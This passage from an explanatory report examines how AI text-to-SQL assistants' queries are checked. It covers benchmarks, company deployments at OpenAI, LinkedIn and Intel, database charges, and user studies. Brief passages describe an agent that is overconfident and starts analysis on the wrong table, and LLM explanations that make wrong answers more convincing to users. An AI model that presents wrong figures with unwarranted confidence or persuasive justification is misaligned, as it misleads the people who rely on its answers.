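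2. Run the query with a limit on how much data it may read, and inspect the result.
3. Have a model review the query in a single call.
4. If a wrong answer would be expensive, run synthetic execution and reverse translation at the same time.
5. Have an analyst check any figure that will go into a budget or a published report.

Query A, which returned €280, should fail at the first step if the rules include a grain check. If they don't, it may reach a user who made a casual request, because a single review could easily miss the repeated row.

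The assistant also needs a way to tell which requests belong in the fourth step. *EllieSQL* (2025) sends more complex requests to more expensive generators. Complexity is a poor guide to how serious a mistake would be, though. The manager's revenue question is simple, but the answer may determine next year's spending. It would be better for the assistant to ask what the figure is for, or let the user request a full check.

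Bouattour, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, measured the effect of lightweight validation on data from the chipmaker Intel. They gave GPT-4.1 30 questions based on real queries, along with the schemas of the tables it needed. Their validation step used fixed rules to find malformed SQL and asked the model to try again. They also tested adding example queries and written descriptions of the tables and columns.

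| Set-up | Correct | Ran but wrong | Failed to run | Average time | Relative model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 13 | 8 | 9 | 2.1 s | 1.0 |
| With validation | 14 | 11 | 5 | 3.4 s | 1.4 |
| With descriptions | 17 | 5 | 8 | 3.0 s | 1.8 |
| With descriptions and examples | 25 | 3 | 2 | 5.2 s | 3.2 |
| With all three | 27 | 3 | 0 | 6.1 s | 3.7 |

Validation alone made four more queries run, but only one more was correct, so the number of wrong results rose from 8 to 11. Descriptions and examples cost more but nearly doubled the number of correct answers. Validation was more useful once the model had good information, and it then turned the last two failures into correct answers. Thirty questions are too few for precise rates, but a company with poorly documented tables should probably pay for documentation first.

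### Database charges

Some cloud databases charge for the amount of data each query reads. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the data of a simulated food-delivery company, stored in Google's BigQuery. BigQuery charged $6.25 per tebibyte read (about 1.1 terabytes), and each query was limited to reading 20 gibibytes, so no query could cost more than about 12 cents. Without the limit, a query that read the whole 941-gigabyte database would have cost over $5.

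Agents can run many queries for one task, so database charges add up. The experiments cost $6,160 in database charges and $14,502 in model charges, so the database accounted for about 30% of the total. A company that looks only at its bill from the AI developer would miss the database charges.

The assistant has to run the query anyway to get an answer, but checks that read the real data again add to the bill. Counting the rows and distinct orders behind Query A means reading some of the same columns twice, and running eight attempts instead of one can multiply the charge by eight. If each attempt read the 20-gibibyte limit, the eight would cost nearly a dollar per request. Static checks avoid these charges, and synthetic execution reads only a few invented rows.

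### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI's assistant checks its work as it goes. Xu and colleagues explain that if a step returns no rows because of a bad join or filter, the assistant looks for the cause, changes its approach and tries again. It keeps the whole history of the task, so later steps can use what it learned from earlier failures.

A wrong number may be harder to notice than an empty result. In *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, a talk about the same system, Xu describes an agent that lacked enough context and put the number of ChatGPT users at 5 million instead of 800 million. Comparing the answer with an existing dashboard would catch such an error. At the time of the talk, the team was still planning to make this comparison a regular validation step.

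Choosing the wrong table is another problem. Emma Tang, who leads the team, told VentureBeat that the model tends to be overconfident that it has found the right table and starts the analysis too soon. The team changed the prompt to make the model compare more sources first, which improved the results. The model also rates its own work at the end of each task. Tang calls it "fairly good" at this but gives no error rate.

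To find out whether a change has made the agent worse, the team keeps a set of important questions with hand-written reference queries. For each question:

1. The agent writes a new query.
2. The test system runs both the new query and the reference query.
3. A model compares the two queries and their results, then gives a score and an explanation.

The comparison allows for differences that don't matter, such as another way of writing a date filter or an extra column. Xu says the system converts the SQL into a tree of its parts before comparing it, so that differences in wording affect the result less. The team can also read the agent's reasoning when a test fails. In one case, the agent had chosen a curated table instead of a raw one because it interpreted the question as being about dashboards.

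These tests run continuously during development. If the manager's revenue question were in the set and an update made the agent add Query A's join, the result would change from €180 to €280 and the test should fail. But the tests catch such errors only for questions in the set and others like them.

### LinkedIn's SQL assistant

*Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that helps employees of LinkedIn, the professional networking site, write database queries. The chatbot can't access the data, so it can't run a query or inspect a result. It uses the database's `EXPLAIN` command to check that the query is valid, and the user then runs the query.

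Experts from ten parts of the company wrote 133 test questions with reference queries. Because company data often has several suitable tables, 60% of the questions had more than one accepted answer. Reviewers scored the chatbot's queries from 1 to 5, where 5 is fully correct and 4 is close to correct.

Experts rated the answers to 124 of the questions and gave 53% of them a 4 or 5. Not all of these answers would be safe to use, because the scoring guide gives an incorrect date filter as an example of a minor fault that still earns a 4. Query B, which left out March and returned €250, might therefore count as close to correct. Wrong filters were the most common fault, found in 24% of the answers, compared with 4% for wrong joins.

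LinkedIn's self-correction step shows how easily a reader can mistake one kind of improvement for another. In a slide from a talk, LinkedIn (2024) lists its effect in three columns:

| Column on the slide | Meaning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Table recall | Share of the reference query's tables that the chatbot's query uses | +2% |
| Field recall | The same for columns | +1% |
| Hallucination % | How often the chatbot uses tables or columns that don't exist | −14% |

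None of these columns measures whether the answer is right. The later paper reports the same three changes, in percentage points, for the full system compared with a version that lacks the repair step and the agent that looks up missing tables. With the full system, the share of queries that the database accepted as valid rose from 76% to 96%, but the share rated correct or close to correct rose only from 47% to 48%, about one more acceptable answer in 133 questions. GPT-4o gave these ratings, and each version ran only once, so even that small gain could be chance.

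Self-correction still helps people who would otherwise have to fix invented column names, but it does very little about queries that run and return the wrong number. Example queries and better descriptions of the data made a much larger difference, as they did at Intel.

### Satisfaction, accuracy and errors stopped

The chatbot's users were happier than the expert ratings might suggest. In a survey, 95% said its queries were at least passable, which could mean they needed some changes, and only 39% called them very good or excellent. The chatbot had over 300 weekly users, about 20% of whom came back the following week. Users pasted its code into the SQL editor in a third of chat sessions. People may find even a wrong query useful as a starting point, which is reasonable when they can read SQL and intend to edit it.

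OpenAI's team estimates that its agent saves two to four hours per query, according to VentureBeat. An extra minute of checking would be small compared with that. But the estimate doesn't include the time someone might lose by acting on a wrong answer.

Other companies also report mainly on usage and speed. *Unified Context-Intent Embeddings for Scalable Text-to-SQL* (2026), sysdesign-wiki's summary of a Pinterest engineering post, reports that 40% of Pinterest's analysts used the company's data agent within two months of launch. Salesforce's *How We Built a Text-To-SQL AI Agent to Get Instant Answers* says that technical staff used to spend dozens of hours a week on custom queries, and that users now get answers in minutes.

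Anthropic's figure of about 95% is more informative than the number of users because it measures accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of that accuracy comes from the generator and how much from the checks.

No public account of a company's assistant appears to include how many wrong answers its checks stopped in everyday use, or how many correct ones they blocked. So far, the evidence that checks prevent errors comes from benchmarks and small tests, and the evidence from deployments mostly shows that people like having the assistant.

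### How well users find and fix errors

Many companies treat the user as the last check. In the study by Ipeirotis and Zheng, people who knew SQL finished each task 31% faster with an assistant than by writing the query themselves, but made more errors. As a result, both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour (4.6 and 4.2). In the 11 sessions with usable recordings, positive remarks during a task did not reliably indicate that the answer was right.

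*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better tools help people repair queries. The 26 participants, from beginners to experienced SQL users, worked on queries written by older models. Depending on the task, they could edit the SQL directly, read a step-by-step explanation, see a diagram of the query, or correct it by talking to a chatbot.

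| Help available | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing only | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds |

Chance could easily explain the differences in accuracy and time. Half of the participants still ranked the step-by-step explanation as the most useful, and most said it helped them find errors. The chatbot was the least popular, partly because it sometimes introduced new mistakes while fixing old ones.

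Every query in this experiment was wrong, so the experiment measures error repair, not how often people notice errors. Participants had a reason to keep looking for a fault. Someone whose assistant is right 19 times out of 20 has much less reason to look, and would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

*SQLucid* (2024) presents a more interactive tool, which links each part of a query to an explanation the user can edit. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that its 30 test users completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 67% and 56% for two earlier tools, one of which was the step-by-step tool that Ning and colleagues adapted. Users' average confidence was also higher, at 6.4 out of 7 compared with 5.3 and 3.8. Higher confidence is helpful if it rises mainly when the answer is right, but averages can't show whether it did.

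### Explanations and false trust

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They recruited high-school graduates who had some background in these subjects but would struggle to solve the problems. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight AI answers. Half of the answers were wrong.

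The table gives the share of correct and wrong answers that participants accepted. The figures for wrong answers follow from the paper's accuracy scores.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
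| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. People clearly accepted fewer wrong answers only when they saw arguments both for and against, though they still accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

People who saw the full reasoning made as many correct judgments as those who saw the two-sided explanation, so the results don't clearly support the abstract's claim that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With about 200 judgments per group, a difference of six percentage points could be due to chance. The study is useful mainly as a warning that a fluent justification doesn't protect the user, and it did not test database queries.

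A list of assumptions lets the user compare each one with what they meant, unlike an argument that the answer is right. OpenAI's agent summarizes its assumptions and links to the query results, while LinkedIn's chatbot lists assumptions for the user to verify. Neither company reports how often users find errors this way.

For the revenue question, a good note on Query B might be "European customers, all dates, before refunds." The manager could see that the query ignored March, and a manager who expected refunds to be subtracted could object. As with reverse translation, the model has to write the note from the query, not the request.

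For Query A, the note "European customers, March 2026, before refunds" would accurately describe what the query was meant to do, but the €280 total would still be wrong, and the note could make it look more trustworthy. Showing the rows behind the total would help more because order 1 would appear twice, although this works for four rows and not for 40,000.

Users can also judge a small example without reading any SQL. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had a model write several candidate queries for each question in Spider. Their system then searched for simple data on which the candidates gave different results, and asked people who couldn't program to choose the right result. These choices identified the correct query 75% of the time, the same accuracy as the experts who originally labeled Spider.

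An assistant could ask the manager, "If one €100 order contains two products, is the revenue €100 or €200?" Anyone who runs a shop can answer that, and the answer would rule out Query A. The method works only if at least one candidate query doesn't have the fault. It also takes up the user's time, so it makes more sense for a figure that people will use every month than for a one-off question.
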